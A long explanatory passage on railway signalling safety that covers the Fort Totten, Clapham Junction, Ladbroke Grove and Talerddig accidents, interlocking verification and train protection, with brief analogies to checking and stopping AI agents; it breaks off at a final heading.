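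Five days before the accident, a crew working on circuit B2-304 replaced one of the devices that connected this equipment to the rails. They had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to get the relay to pick up. At that setting, the transmitter's amplifier produced bursts of unwanted oscillation strong enough to reach the receiver through the metal racks instead of the rails. The coded signal was driving the amplifier, so the bursts came in time with the code, and the receiver responded to them as it would to the real signal. When a train diverted the real signal, the false one kept the relay up.

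So the circuit was fail-safe against faults that removed the signal, but this fault supplied a signal. The technicians could not have avoided it simply by keeping the power low. In later tests, B2-304 worked properly at both 30 and 60 per cent power, and on other equipment the oscillation sometimes appeared when the power was reduced.

For five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train, and the NTSB found no record of any driver reporting a problem. The control system sent each train its permitted speed through the rails, but only where it detected a train. An undetected train on B2-304 therefore received no speed command, which its onboard equipment treated as a command to stop. The train slowed, coasted onto the next circuit, where the system detected it again, and carried on.

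On 22 June, train 214 entered the circuit at about 25 miles an hour. Its driver was controlling the speed by hand and had been slowing for a train ahead. This time the train was going too slowly to coast through, and it stopped entirely within the 738-foot circuit. Train 112, running automatically behind it, had also stopped. After about 17 seconds it received a command for 55 miles an hour and accelerated.

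The driver of train 112 could not see the whole rear of train 214 until she was 470 feet away. The NTSB calculated that even if she had braked at that instant, her train would still have hit it at about 24 miles an hour. She applied the emergency brake, but the trains collided at about 49 miles an hour, killing her and others.

Stopping a train that receives no command is itself a fail-safe rule, and it makes sense if you consider only that train. Here the rule stopped train 214 in the one place where the system could not protect it from the train behind.

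### What Rosslyn had already shown

This kind of failure had happened on Metrorail before. On 7 June 2005, trains were queuing in the tunnel near Rosslyn station, and one stopped in the middle of a 900-foot track circuit that did not detect it. The driver of the next train saw it and stopped about 50 feet short. When the first train moved on, the second took its place and went undetected too. The driver of a third train stopped about 20 feet short of the second.

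One of the drivers had reported a problem with speed commands. An engineer learned of the incident about an hour and a half later, when he overheard somebody mention it. He and his colleagues suspected a fault between two cables but never confirmed it. They replaced every part of the circuit, and one of them kept the old equipment in his office. When investigators tested it in 2009, they found oscillation similar to that at Fort Totten. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had sometimes failed to detect trains since at least October 1988, when the data began.

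The engineers had not found the cause, but they had learned that a faulty circuit could detect a train near its ends and miss one in the middle. Technicians normally tested a circuit by laying an electrical connection across the rails to imitate an axle and checking that the relay dropped. The standing instructions, dated 1982, required this test at only one place, ten feet inside the transmitter end. Twelve days after the near-collisions, Metrorail issued a bulletin that required a test in the middle as well. A second bulletin, in 2006, required tests at both ends and in the middle when technicians combined parts from two manufacturers, as they later did on B2-304.

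None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the Fort Totten accident knew about the new procedure, although they had worked for Metrorail for an average of 15 years. Managers had sent out the bulletins but left the 1982 instructions in force, and the form for recording tests had boxes only for the two ends. One supervisor knew of a bulletin but thought it applied to a different device. A senior manager thought some technicians had probably received the bulletins and others had not, but he could not check because Metrorail kept the signed receipts for only two years. A new instruction requiring three tests was still an unapproved draft.

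On 17 June 2009, after the crew had replaced the device, maintenance technicians tested B2-304 in the old way, at the transmitter end, and it passed. The crew's leader said that she had tested it in three places that morning, as she preferred to, and that it had passed each time. The recorded data were too erratic to show whether it had. After the accident, investigators found that the transmitter end was the only place where the circuit reliably detected anything, and that it could not detect a test connection in the middle.

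Passing a test could be weak evidence that a circuit worked. Staff adjusted and verified another circuit at Fort Totten six times between December 2007 and April 2009, but the recorded data show that it kept failing to detect trains. The failures stopped only when staff replaced its transmitter and receiver equipment in August 2009.

### How staff came to treat the alarms

Metrorail's computers detected a problem with B2-304 during those five days and raised alarms in the control centre. But each week the whole system raised about 5,000 alarms for circuits that seemed to show a train where there was none, and about 3,000 for circuits that seemed to have failed to detect one, an average of one alarm about every 75 seconds. Most came from about 100 of the 3,000 circuits.

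Metrorail had classed these alarms as minor, so the computer acknowledged and deleted each one after 60 seconds if nobody else did. It also removed a train from the controllers' screens, without any alarm, if there had been no sign of that train for 30 seconds. The programmers wanted to clear the "ghost" trains that faulty circuits created more than 1,000 times a week. But the same rule could remove a real train that the circuits had stopped detecting.

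The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, who could not have been expected to foresee the collision. It was also unclear what they were supposed to do about such an alarm. The driver of train 112, by contrast, had probably learned to trust the automatic system, since in her experience it stopped and started trains correctly.

Maintenance staff also had a warning. After replacing the device, the crew saw B2-304 flickering between "clear" and "occupied" with no train on it. They watched two trains pass and believed that the circuit had detected both, but recorded data show that it missed the first. They reported the flickering and went off duty. The control centre opened a repair order, but nobody acted on it before the accident. The crew's supervisor said that faulty equipment should be shut down, but "the mentality now is move trains." Staff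 gave priority to faults that delayed trains, and a circuit that wrongly shows "clear" delays very few.

### Checking the detector

Absolute block working might have prevented the Fort Totten collision. Once a signaller has turned the indicator to "train on line", the section stays closed until somebody has seen the tail lamp leave it. Metrorail's control system kept no record that a train had entered a section and not yet left. It calculated each speed command from what the circuits showed at that moment, so when train 214 disappeared from one circuit without appearing on the next, it treated the track as empty.

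The engineers at Rosslyn had turned to absolute block in 2005 while they looked for the fault. Under Metrorail's rules, this meant that staff posted at the limits of the section had to confirm that each train had left before another could enter. A signaller may forget a train that a track circuit would detect, and a track circuit may fail to detect a train that the signallers' procedure still counts as present. Using both methods helps only if staff keep the track closed when the two disagree, which is hard to sustain if that happens thousands of times a week.

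Metrorail could also find bad circuits by comparing each with the next. After Rosslyn, its engineers wrote a program that searched the records for trains that seemed to leave a circuit less than three seconds after reaching the next one. Even a four-car train takes longer than that to cross between circuits, so the first circuit must have stopped detecting the train before it left. The engineers ran the program weekly for about a year, then handed it to the maintenance department and recommended monthly use. Some managers said that staff had kept this up, but the superintendent responsible could find no records of it. B2-304 failed to detect almost every train, so a daily search would probably have caught the fault before the accident.

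Software that oversees AI agents could use both kinds of evidence. An agent's report that it has finished with a database is like the message "train out of section". A separate program could check the database directly, as a track circuit checks the track, and find a change that the agent had left half done. Its operators would need to test it by planting such changes, including where they did not expect it to fail, and investigate whenever it disagreed with the agents' reports. Even then, it would miss an agent that was about to act on data that had changed since the agent read it.

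## How does interlocking prevent conflicting permissions?

A track circuit can show that a junction is empty, but not that only one train is about to enter it. If two trains approach an empty junction on lines that cross, a signaller who considers each train separately could clear the signals for both. Interlocking prevents this by making each permission depend on the permissions already in force.

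### From levers to data

In 1842 the Stockton and Hartlepool line protected three junctions with a single signal, a disc on a 30-foot pole. Trains could go round the curve between Stockton and Hartlepool when the disc was up, and run to or from Ferryhill when it was down. Because the disc could not be in both positions, the pointsman could not admit both kinds of traffic at once. But no signal covered two trains arriving together at the junction for Ferryhill, and the railway left that to the pointsman's judgement.

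Busier junctions needed a signal for each line, which made contradictory signals possible. In *On the Fixed Signals of Railways* (1874), the engineer Richard Rapier explained that signals had proved insufficient without machinery to coordinate them with the points, and he listed more than a dozen designs. Most used a lever frame, a row of levers in the signal box connected by rods or wires to the signals and points. In a typical frame, pulling a lever slides a metal bar, which pushes a wedge into a notch in another lever's bar. The second lever then cannot move until the signaller puts the first one back. The same movement therefore reserves the track and blocks any conflicting reservation, as with the switch on Tyer's tablet instrument.

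The rules such a frame enforces fit in a small table. For example, a junction might have three routes: A and B, which follow the two tracks of a main line, and C, which leads to a branch. A train on C starts along B's track, turns off at a set of points and crosses A's track.

| Route | Position of the points | Routes that must not be set |
|---|---|---|
| A | Straight | C |
| B | Straight | C |
| C | Turned | A and B |

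Each of the three routes can be set or not set, which makes eight combinations. The table allows five: no route, A alone, B alone, C alone, and A with B. It rules out A with C, B with C, and all three together.

Route A needs the points straight even though its train never runs over them. If they were turned while a train ran along A, a second train that failed to stop at B's signal would cross A's path. With the points straight, the second train would stay on B's track. Engineers call this flank protection. *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables* (Vanit-Anunchai, 2014) describes it at Panthong, a Thai station with 20 routes. The station's table is much longer than the one above. One route there conflicts with six others and needs eight track circuits to be clear.

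Relays later replaced the sliding bars, and engineers wired the table's rules into circuits. Signal A can show green only when current flows through a chain of relay contacts. One contact closes only if C is not set, another only if the points lie straight, and others only if the track is clear. If any contact is open, the signal stays red.

A computer interlocking stores the table as data. Belgian railways have used one such system since 1992, according to *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (Busard, Cappart and colleagues, 2015). Engineers write "application data" for each station, listing the conditions for setting each route and the actions that follow. Because they do this by hand, they can leave out a condition.

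### From the request to the release

Suppose the signaller at the three-route junction requests route C to send a train to the branch. The interlocking checks that neither A nor B is set, that the points are free to move and that the track is clear. It then reserves the route and commands the points to move. Because the points may not move as commanded, the interlocking compares the commanded position with the one that the points' own equipment reports. The signal clears only when the two agree. Under what is called route locking, the interlocking refuses requests for A and B and does not move the points until it releases route C.

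Approach locking prevents the signaller from cancelling a route in the normal way once the signal has cleared and a train occupies the track leading up to the signal. Without it, the signaller could turn the signal red and release the points at once, but the driver may already have seen green and be too close to stop. The points could then move just ahead of the train, or under it. Panthong has an emergency release, but it takes effect only after four minutes. By then the train should either have stopped or have entered the route, where track circuits can detect it. The delay depends on an assumption about time, as time-interval working did, but the track circuits provide a second safeguard.

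The interlocking releases the route automatically after the train has passed. A track circuit reading "clear" is not enough to show this, since it may have read "clear" before the train arrived, so the interlocking checks that something has moved along the route in the right order. On one Panthong route, a particular circuit must become occupied and then clear, the next one must become occupied, and those behind must all be clear.

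In large stations, holding the whole route until the train has left it wastes capacity. *Verification of railway interlocking* (Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues, 2016) describes sequential release, which frees each part of the route as the train clears it. At the three-route junction, B could become available once the last coach had left B's track, while A would stay locked until the train had cleared the crossing. More trains can then use the junction, but engineers also have to check more situations.

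### Who asks and who permits

According to Vanit-Anunchai, the signaller only requests that a signal be cleared, and the interlocking determines whether the signal clears. The authority to enter a route therefore comes from a mechanism that neither has nor needs timetable information.

This separation limits the harm that a bad request can do. If the signaller requests C while a train is running on A, the interlocking blocks the request and the branch train waits. If the signaller requests C when the train should take B, the interlocking may allow it, and the train will go to the wrong place but without meeting another train. The same holds if a program makes the requests. HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, has software that can set routes automatically, and a mistake in its planning would be more likely to cause delay or misrouting than a collision.

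An AI agent could take the requester's place in the same way. Even if it planned badly, it would not obtain conflicting permissions, as long as the conflict table was correct and the agent could not act without permission.

The interlocking does not ensure that every waiting train eventually gets to move, a property called liveness. At the three-route junction, C needs both A and B to be free. If the signaller grants every request for A or B as it arrives, and their trains keep overlapping, the branch train may wait all day. Vanit-Anunchai also found many deadlocks without a collision when analysing Panthong's table. Removing them required modelling two things that signallers normally do but the table does not mention: setting a route only when a train is waiting for it, and cancelling routes. Planning to keep traffic moving can stay outside the interlocking, but somebody still has to do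 it well.

### Checking every situation in advance

An engineer can check a three-route table by eye. Each route can be set or unset, so 14 routes have 16,384 combinations and 32 have more than four billion. Checking the table alone only requires checking each pair of routes, and 32 routes have just 496 pairs, but the harder errors depend on the order of events.

If someone leaves A out of C's row and also omits the requirement that A have the points straight, the interlocking will still block A once C is set, because A's row lists C as a conflicting route. A tester who sets C and then requests A will find nothing wrong. But if the signaller sets A first and then requests C, the interlocking will allow both.

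A model checker is a program that tries every possible order of events in a model. The model's state is a list of facts, such as which routes are set, how the points lie and where the trains are. From the starting state, the program works out every possible next state, then every state that can follow those, until it finds no new ones. An engineer specifies a property that should hold in all these states, such as "A and C are never both set". If a reachable state breaks the property, the program prints the steps that lead there. If none does, the property is proved for the model. Some model checkers represent huge sets of states as formulas instead of listing them one by one, but their results mean the same thing.

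Busard and colleagues applied this method to Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes, seven sets of points and seven track circuits. A translation program turned the station's application data into a model of the interlocking. They built the model of the trains separately, from the track layout. If both had come from the application data, a mistake there could have appeared in both models and gone unnoticed.

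They then checked 139 properties. Some required that two trains never occupy the same place, that no train derails, and that no points move while a train is on them. Others concerned the interlocking, for example that it never sets incompatible routes together or leaves a signal green after a train has passed it. The interlocking properties help engineers find the faulty line of data, which may not be obvious from the record of a simulated collision. To test the method, Busard and colleagues put errors into the data. After they removed one lock, the model checker found a sequence in which two trains collided head-on.

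The proof holds only under the model's assumptions. Trains in the Namêche model obey signals, have no speed, and never stop partway once they start. Only one route command can arrive at each step, so a second request can't arrive between checking a route and reserving it. In the model, a track circuit registers as occupied whenever a train is on it, which was not the case at Fort Totten. In Vanit-Anunchai's model, trains also have no length. Some of these simplifications probably matter little, but a train that ignores a red signal could cause a collision even if the station's interlocking had passed every check.

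The other difficulty is size. Limbrée and colleagues tried to check Braine-l'Alleud, a Belgian station with 32 routes, using the program that had worked for Namêche, but it did not finish within a day. When they limited the check to 16 of the routes, computing the reachable states alone took six days.

They therefore split the station into a left and a right half with 16 routes each. The halves interact mainly at the platforms, which trains can enter from either end. Each platform has two locks. Call them L and R. The left half sets L when it sends a train to the platform, and the right half sets R. The model checker had to prove a separate promise, or contract, about each half:

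- If the left half shows green towards the platform, L is locked and R is free.
- If the right half shows green towards the platform, R is locked and L is free.

Both signals can't be green, because L would have to be locked and free at the same time. So the two contracts together rule out a head-on collision at the platform, and the program doesn't have to explore the combined states of both halves. Properties that concern only one half, such as whether its points can move under a train, need no contract.

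A newer algorithm also helped, checking ten properties of the undivided station in 80 seconds. Splitting is still useful for larger railways, where separate interlockings control neighbouring areas. The proof treats each lock as a single value, immediately visible to both sides. But two real computers connected by a cable would each have a copy, and if one copy were out of date, the result could be the kind of stale read that made Dijkstra's first pair of flags fail.

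### The old wire at Clapham Junction

On the morning of 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train rounded a curve near Clapham Junction, in south London, and hit the back of a stationary train. It then struck an empty train coming the other way. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured. The driver had not passed any signal at danger. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) traced the collision to a wire in the relay room that should have been fully disconnected.

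The signal behind the stationary train was two weeks old. Its current was supposed to pass through the contacts of two relays, DM and DL, each controlled by a track circuit beyond the signal. In the old arrangement, a wire ran directly from DM to a fuse. The new design routed the current from DM through DL before the fuse, so that a train on either track circuit would turn the signal red.

A technician installed the new wires on Sunday 27 November but left the old one attached to the fuse. He disconnected its other end from DM and pushed it aside, without cutting it back or covering the bare metal. Two Sundays later he replaced the relay next to DM. The work disturbed the old wire, which sprang back against its former terminal and made it possible for current to bypass DL.

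When the stationary train occupied DL's track circuit, the relay dropped as it should. Engineers who looked through its glass case after the collision could see that it had. The design was sound and the detector worked, but the extra wire stopped the relay from controlling the signal, which still showed yellow and so allowed a driver to pass.

The railway relied on the installer, a supervisor and a testing engineer to prevent this. The supervisor spent 27 November working outside with another team and never entered the relay room. The testing engineer carried out a functional test, which checks that signals respond as they should. Even a thorough functional test might well have missed the fault that day, because the old wire was not yet touching the terminal. In a wire count, someone other than the installer compares the number of wires on each terminal with the diagram. This would have found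 the fault, because the fuse had two wires and the diagram showed one.

A written instruction required this count. The testing engineer did not think the count was his job, but he signed a certificate stating that the work complied with the instruction. Hidden also considered two other experienced testers, neither of whom would have had the wires counted if they had been in charge. One had drafted that certificate without reading the instruction properly. The other, who had been responsible for testing across the region, believed the instruction was not yet in force.

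The technician accepted almost all the blame, which Hidden thought was unfair. In 16 years nobody had told him to cut back old wires, and many colleagues apparently worked the same way. Leaving the wire on the fuse was unlike him, and Hidden concluded that someone had interrupted the technician just before he finished. Constant work had probably also dulled his concentration. In the 13 weeks before the accident, 28 per cent of the workforce had worked seven days every week.

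Something similar happened in August 2017, when a passenger train leaving London Waterloo hit a stationary engineering train at 13 miles an hour. Nobody was hurt. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) found that testers had added temporary wiring to get round a problem and left it in place when the line reopened. The wiring misdirected the points. The investigators worried that the railway was forgetting the lessons of Clapham.

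### The missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

Two months after the Waterloo collision, signalling software in Wales failed in a way that counting wires could not have detected. Since 2011, computers had controlled the Cambrian lines by sending each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a stated point. An interlocking checked the routes. A second computer, the radio block centre, sent trains their authorities and the speed limits that applied. A third, called GEST, stored the temporary speed limits that signallers entered.

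Late on 19 October 2017, equipment on a train tried to reclaim part of a movement authority that it had given up and that now belonged to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself, as its designers had intended for such conflicts. These restarts happened ten to twelve times a year. The restart erased the temporary speed limits from the centre's memory, and GEST should have sent them again.

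It did not, but the signallers' screen showed every speed limit in place. Their procedure required them to compare the screen with a printed list before letting trains run, and the two matched. The next morning, three trains crossed the affected line without their drivers reporting anything. The fourth ran at about 80 kilometres an hour through a limit of 30, set to give people at a level crossing enough warning. Its driver then reported a fault with the cab display. There was no accident, and nothing suggests that the interlocking allowed conflicting routes. The trains had permission to be where they were, but that permission lacked the speed limits that should have come with it.

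The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) explains why the signallers' check did not work that night. European rules set a target for this kind of equipment of less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. GEST met a lower standard, so the supplier, Ansaldo STS, added the human check to make up the difference. The check works only if the screen and the upload cannot fail together.

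One part of GEST's program both sent the limits to the radio block centre and updated the screen with what the radio block centre sent back. When this part stopped, probably because of a corrupted database entry, the screen kept its old contents. Two neighbouring parts of the program went on confirming every half second that their connections to the other computers were working, so no alarm sounded. The signallers checked the screen conscientiously, but the information on it was out of date. Investigators could not be certain about the corruption, because staff had deleted the database and overwritten logs while trying to restore the service.

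This was a single point of failure, one fault that could defeat the whole arrangement. The designers could have removed it by giving the screen a separate path to the data, or by adding an alarm for the part that stopped. But nobody had written down that the paths must be separate. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and the team in Spain that wrote the program probably never knew the paths had to be separate. The supplier's list of hazards said that the screen must always agree with the radio block centre, but the test for this did not cover a failure inside GEST.

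The safety argument for GEST came largely from another railway. Ansaldo STS was developing a similar version for a French high-speed line, and the safety report for the Cambrian lines stated that the French version met its requirements but did not mention that its design was unfinished. Before the French line opened, its designers changed the radio block centre to keep temporary limits in memory that survives a restart. They did this so that track maintenance staff would not have to confirm the limits after every restart, but it also removed the danger of losing them. The Cambrian version kept the old memory, and its safety argument still relied on the French system, which no longer worked the same way.

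Two reviewers might have noticed the problem. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, asked for proof that someone had fully assessed the French version, and gave the request its most serious rating. Ansaldo STS replied that its French customer had not required a separate safety case for GEST, and instead sent that customer's review of the whole signalling system. The assessor accepted this and closed the question before the French line opened, so it never learned of the later change. Network Rail, which was buying the system, also reviewed the documents, but it didn't notice that the requirement for separate paths was missing or that the safety argument took an unusual form. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch thought that Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine the details, and found that it had not asked its expert groups or the assessor to examine GEST's specifications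 critically.

Since May 2022, the Cambrian lines have used memory that survives a restart, according to a letter from the rail regulator (Stewart, 2024, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*). The letter also includes a comparison by HS1, whose interlockings hold the temporary limits themselves. If HS1's control system restarts, it reads the limits back from the interlockings, so the screen shows the limits in force.

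Network Rail tested the new Cambrian software, but Stewart notes that the tests were not a significant part of the case for trusting it, because testing cannot guarantee that software will always work. That case depends mainly on whether the developers followed the required standards. Assessors judge this by reviewing documents, as they did the first time.

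## What happens when a train does not stop?

Tokens, block instruments and interlocking control which trains may enter a section, but they did not stop the newspaper train that left Thorpe-le-Soken against its signals in 1931. Railways have therefore added equipment that warns the driver or applies the brakes. How much this equipment can do depends on the train's braking distance.

### Braking distance

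Suppose a train is moving at speed *v* and slows at a steady rate *a*. It takes *v/a* seconds to stop, and its average speed during that time is *v*/2. Multiplying the two gives the braking distance:

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

At 80 kilometres an hour, or 22.2 metres per second, a train that slows at 0.6 m/s² needs about 410 metres to stop. If it slows at only 0.3 m/s², it needs about 820 metres. At either rate, doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance.

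Stronger brakes do not always help, because a train slows through friction between its wheels and the rails. If braking requires more friction than the rails can supply, the wheels slide. Engineers express the available friction as a coefficient of friction, roughly the greatest friction force divided by the weight on the wheel. A train braking on all its wheels on level track can slow at no more than this coefficient times 9.81 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity.

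*Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), a report by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), gives typical values of the coefficient. Clean rails have a coefficient above 0.15, whether wet or dry. On a damp autumn morning it is often between 0.05 and 0.09, and a film of crushed leaves can lower it further. The class 158 diesel trains in that collision normally slow at about 0.88 m/s² under full braking. This needs a coefficient of about 0.09, so on many autumn mornings they need help to brake as designed.

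### Warnings and train stops

Britain's Automatic Warning System sounds a bell in the cab as the train approaches a green signal and a horn for anything more restrictive. If the driver does not press a button within a few seconds of the horn, the brakes come on. If the driver presses it, the driver stays in control of the train. The horn is the same for yellow and red, and on a busy line a driver may cancel it many times in a shift. Pressing the button shows that the driver is awake, but not that they have read the signal correctly.

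A train stop brakes a train that passes a red signal, whether or not the driver responds. In the mechanical kind long used on the London Underground, an arm beside the track rises when the signal is red and strikes a valve on any passing train, which applies the brakes. The train is already at the signal by then, so it needs enough clear track beyond the signal to stop.

Engineers call this clear track an overlap, and on British main lines it is normally 180 metres long. By the formula, a train slowing at 0.6 m/s² can stop within 180 metres only if it passes the signal at less than about 53 kilometres an hour.

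### Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999 a commuter train leaving Paddington station in London passed a red signal, SN109, and hit an incoming express at Ladbroke Grove. Turner (2024), writing for the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, reports that 31 people died and more than 400 were injured. The driver of the commuter train, who had qualified less than two weeks earlier, had cancelled the warning horn. He died in the collision, so Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, could not ask him what he had seen.

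The inquiry found that the signal was hard to read. According to Railway Gazette, low bridges hid the signals, and overhead electric equipment installed in 1995 made the view worse. Drivers often changed tracks, and because the line curved, they had to count across from the left or right to work out which signal applied to them while obstructions repeatedly hid the lights.

Drivers had already passed SN109 at red eight times in the previous six years, which suggests that the driver's inexperience was not the only problem. In February 1998 a high-speed train passed it at red and stopped just short of a Heathrow Express. The high-speed train had automatic protection, but it was not working. A sidelong collision had also happened nearby in 1995. Cullen found "a lamentable failure" by Railtrack, the company that owned the track and signals, to act on the recommendations of the inquiries into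 these two incidents.

The first part of Cullen's report, published in June 2001, made ten recommendations about whether drivers could reliably see and interpret signals. A member of Railtrack's standards staff recalls in an article for ORR that seven of them required changes to the relevant standard. Clearer signals make drivers' mistakes less likely but don't stop the train when a driver still makes one.

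### Automatic braking

Automatic train protection is equipment that brakes a train when it exceeds its permitted speed or movement authority. Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) does this at chosen places. It has an electronic train stop at the signal and usually a speed trap on the approach, made of two loops laid on the track. The first loop starts a timer on the train. If the train reaches the second loop before the time is up, the brakes come on. For example, with loops 15 metres apart and a one-second timer, the trap would brake any train going faster than 54 kilometres an hour.

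The speed trap deals with the main weakness of the train stop by starting to brake a fast train before it reaches the signal. The train may still pass the signal, but the aim is to stop it before the point where it could hit another train. However, nothing checks the train's speed between traps.

Railways also only have to fit TPWS at some signals. ORR's *Train Protection Systems* (2024) explains that the law requires it where passing a red signal could lead to a collision, and on the approach to buffers, certain signals and sharp reductions in speed. In practice, these are the places with the greatest risk, such as junctions. Railways must install a system that supervises the train throughout its journey where this is "reasonably practicable", which means unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety. ORR calls only these continuous systems automatic train protection.

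One such system is the European Train Control System (ETCS), which the Cambrian lines use. (The United States requires comparable equipment, called positive train control, on many lines.) A computer on the train measures speed and distance, and corrects its estimate of the train's position whenever the train passes a beacon on the track. It uses this information to calculate how fast the train can go at each point and still stop before its authority ends.

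Rearranging the braking formula gives the highest safe speed as the square root of 2*ad*, where *a* is the assumed deceleration and *d* is the distance to the stopping point. If the designers assume that a train can slow at 0.6 m/s², it can safely travel at up to 88 kilometres an hour at 500 metres from its stopping point and 39 at 100 metres. A screen in the cab warns the driver as the train nears the limit. If the train exceeds it, the computer applies the normal brakes fully, and if that doesn't slow the train enough, it applies the emergency brake, which the driver cannot release until the train has stopped.

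The calculation is only as accurate as the assumed value of *a*. If the rails allow only 0.3 m/s², a train travelling at 88 kilometres an hour, 500 metres from its stopping point, needs a kilometre to stop. It will run 500 metres too far, even though it was within the computer's limit when it began to brake.

Ordering a train to stop, enforcing that order and physically stopping the train are separate matters. At Ladbroke Grove, the red signal was an order to stop, but nothing enforced it. ETCS enforces the order by applying the brakes, but the train stops in time only if the wheels can grip. Anyone who orders an AI agent to stop likewise needs to know whether software outside the agent enforces the order, and whether anything can still halt the work the agent has begun.

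### The overrun at Talerddig

On the evening of 21 October 2024, a train from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth was due to wait in the passing loop at Talerddig, in mid-Wales, for an eastbound train to pass. The trains were on the same single-track route as the Abermule collision of 1921. The westbound train's movement authority ended at a marker in the loop, and the eastbound train's ended at another marker on the single line beyond, so the two authorities did not conflict.

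RAIB reconstructed what happened from the trains' data recorders. The westbound train was about 640 metres from its marker, travelling at 91 kilometres an hour, when ETCS applied full normal braking. The driver recalled doing the same at about that moment. Six seconds later, with about 500 metres left and the train travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, ETCS applied the emergency brake, which on a class 158 is no stronger than full normal braking.

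The train would have needed about 280 of those 500 metres to stop with good grip. It had to slow at about 0.5 m/s² to stop at the marker, but in the loop it slowed at only 0.29 to 0.39 m/s². It passed the marker at 54 km/h and left the loop at 33 km/h.

Beyond the loop, the line falls by one metre in every 56. The slope alone would accelerate a train at about 0.18 m/s², and the rails were now so slippery that the brakes could at most cancel that acceleration. The train ran on downhill with its brakes fully applied. It was about 1,080 metres past its marker when it hit the eastbound train. It was travelling at 39 kilometres an hour, and the eastbound train at 11. One passenger, Tudor Evans, died, and four people were seriously injured. In RAIB's press release *Report 08/2026* (2026), the chief inspector, Andrew Hall, called it the first fatal train-to-train collision in more than 25 years.

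The grip before the marker was low, but not unusual for Talerddig in October. RAIB found two other reasons the train could not stop there: it approached too fast for the conditions, and neither of its two sanding systems put any sand on the rails.

### The approach speed

The speed limit before the loop fell in steps, from 130 kilometres an hour to 115, then 95, then 50 for trains taking the slower side. The signaller had chosen that side for the westbound train so that the eastbound train, which was climbing the steeper hill, could use the faster side.

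The driver braked lightly twice, then let the train coast for about five and a half seconds when it should already have been slowing for the limit of 50. RAIB compared this with 16 earlier trains. The five that had to stop in the loop had kept braking. The other 11 ran through on the faster side and had released their brakes at about the same place as this driver. Yet the driver knew the train was going into the slower side and could not explain the excess speed.

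The cab display may have contributed. On one of RAIB's three test runs, the equipment was still dealing with the limit of 95 when the warnings for the limit of 50 should have begun, and the first of those warnings never appeared. ORR had raised this problem while the system was being introduced, and was told that an upgrade in 2012 would solve it. RAIB could not establish what was done about it.

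The train company, Transport for Wales, did not know how often ETCS was applying the brakes. One of its trains recorded 17 such interventions in the three weeks before the accident, but the company lacked the software to read the train's recorder and had to ask Network Rail for the data. If it had seen the figures, it might have asked why drivers were reaching the limit so often and discovered the missing warnings.

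RAIB calculated that if the driver had kept braking lightly instead of coasting, the train would have stopped about 30 metres past the marker, still inside the loop.

### Why the sander passed its tests

Sand improves grip and helps break up the film on the rail. When the wheels of a class 158 slide under moderate or heavy braking, its automatic sander is supposed to blow sand under the third pair of wheels. RAIB's simulations showed that the train would have stopped before the marker with sand delivered at the highest rate the maintenance rules allowed, and at the marker or very slightly beyond it at the lowest.

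When the equipment detects sliding, the electrical supply to the sand valve must first pass through an isolation switch in the cab and a relay that prevents sanding at low speed. After the accident, RAIB found faults in both. The relay's fault was intermittent, which makes it the more likely cause. The switch probably failed later, while the train was in storage.

Staff tested the sander by pressing a button under the train and watching for sand. They did this twice on the weekend before the accident, and sand came out both times. But the button's separate supply to the valve bypassed the switch and the relay. The test therefore proved that the hopper held sand, the valve opened and the hoses were clear, but not that sand would come when the wheels slid.

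A fuller test at the depot, nine days before the accident, did start from the sliding detector, and the sander passed. An intermittent fault could have been present then but undetected, or could have developed afterwards. The company had not realised that a fault might stay hidden for up to a fortnight between these fuller tests, while the button still produced sand every day or two. The driver also had no indication in the cab of whether sand was flowing. Relying on the button test resembles the mistake at Fort Totten, where technicians tested a track circuit at the one end where it still worked.

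RAIB also found both hoses blocked with leaf material. It concluded that a working sander would probably have blown them clear, so the blockage was more likely a result of the failure than its cause. The evidence is limited because RAIB could test only two blocked hoses, and it had stored them for more than six months before testing.

The second system was a working emergency sander, which the driver could set off by striking a plunger once the emergency brake was on. If the driver had used it at once, the train would have stopped just past the marker. Even if the driver had waited until the train was leaving the loop, the train would have stopped about 360 metres short of where the trains met.

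The driver said using the emergency sander had not come to mind. Until the train left the loop, it was slowing fast enough to stop shortly afterwards, and in the driver's experience the grip usually improved. The driver was also busy telling the signaller about the slide. Transport for Wales said it would have trained the driver to use the sander, but the driver did not remember this and had never used one. Other drivers RAIB surveyed were unclear about when to use it.

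Transport for Wales has since rewired the test buttons so that the current passes through the switch and the relay.

### The assumption about braking

The signalling had been designed assuming that trains would slow at a predictable rate whatever the state of the rails. Network Rail took the braking figures for class 158 trains from an industry standard that applied only when grip was "normal", a level the standard did not quantify. In a 2010 document, Network Rail acknowledged that the system could not allow for every level of grip without slowing trains too much in ordinary conditions, so drivers would have to adapt when grip was very low.

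RAIB considers a coefficient as low as 0.05 to be a normal autumn condition, and a class 158 cannot reliably achieve the standard's braking rate at that level without sand. So keeping trains apart on this line had come to depend partly on the sander. RAIB found no evidence that any company involved had recognised this. The standard for assessing overruns excluded slippery rails, on the grounds that sanding, cutting back vegetation and other measures dealt with them better. The signalling engineers could therefore rely on the sanders while their maintainers did not know how much depended on them.

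ETCS can include a function that tells trains to assume poorer grip and so brake earlier. In 2011 the Department for Transport agreed that the Cambrian lines did not need this function, noting that the train operator and Network Rail had other arrangements for low grip.

RAIB calls this mismatch between the safety models of the signalling and the trains a "possible" underlying factor, a term it uses when there is some evidence but significant uncertainty. The uncertainty seems to be about what people would have done differently if they had recognised how much the line depended on sand. They might have studied how the sanders could fail or maintained them better, and that might have exposed the hidden fault. There is much stronger evidence that the train needed sand to stop at the marker.

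### Beyond the marker

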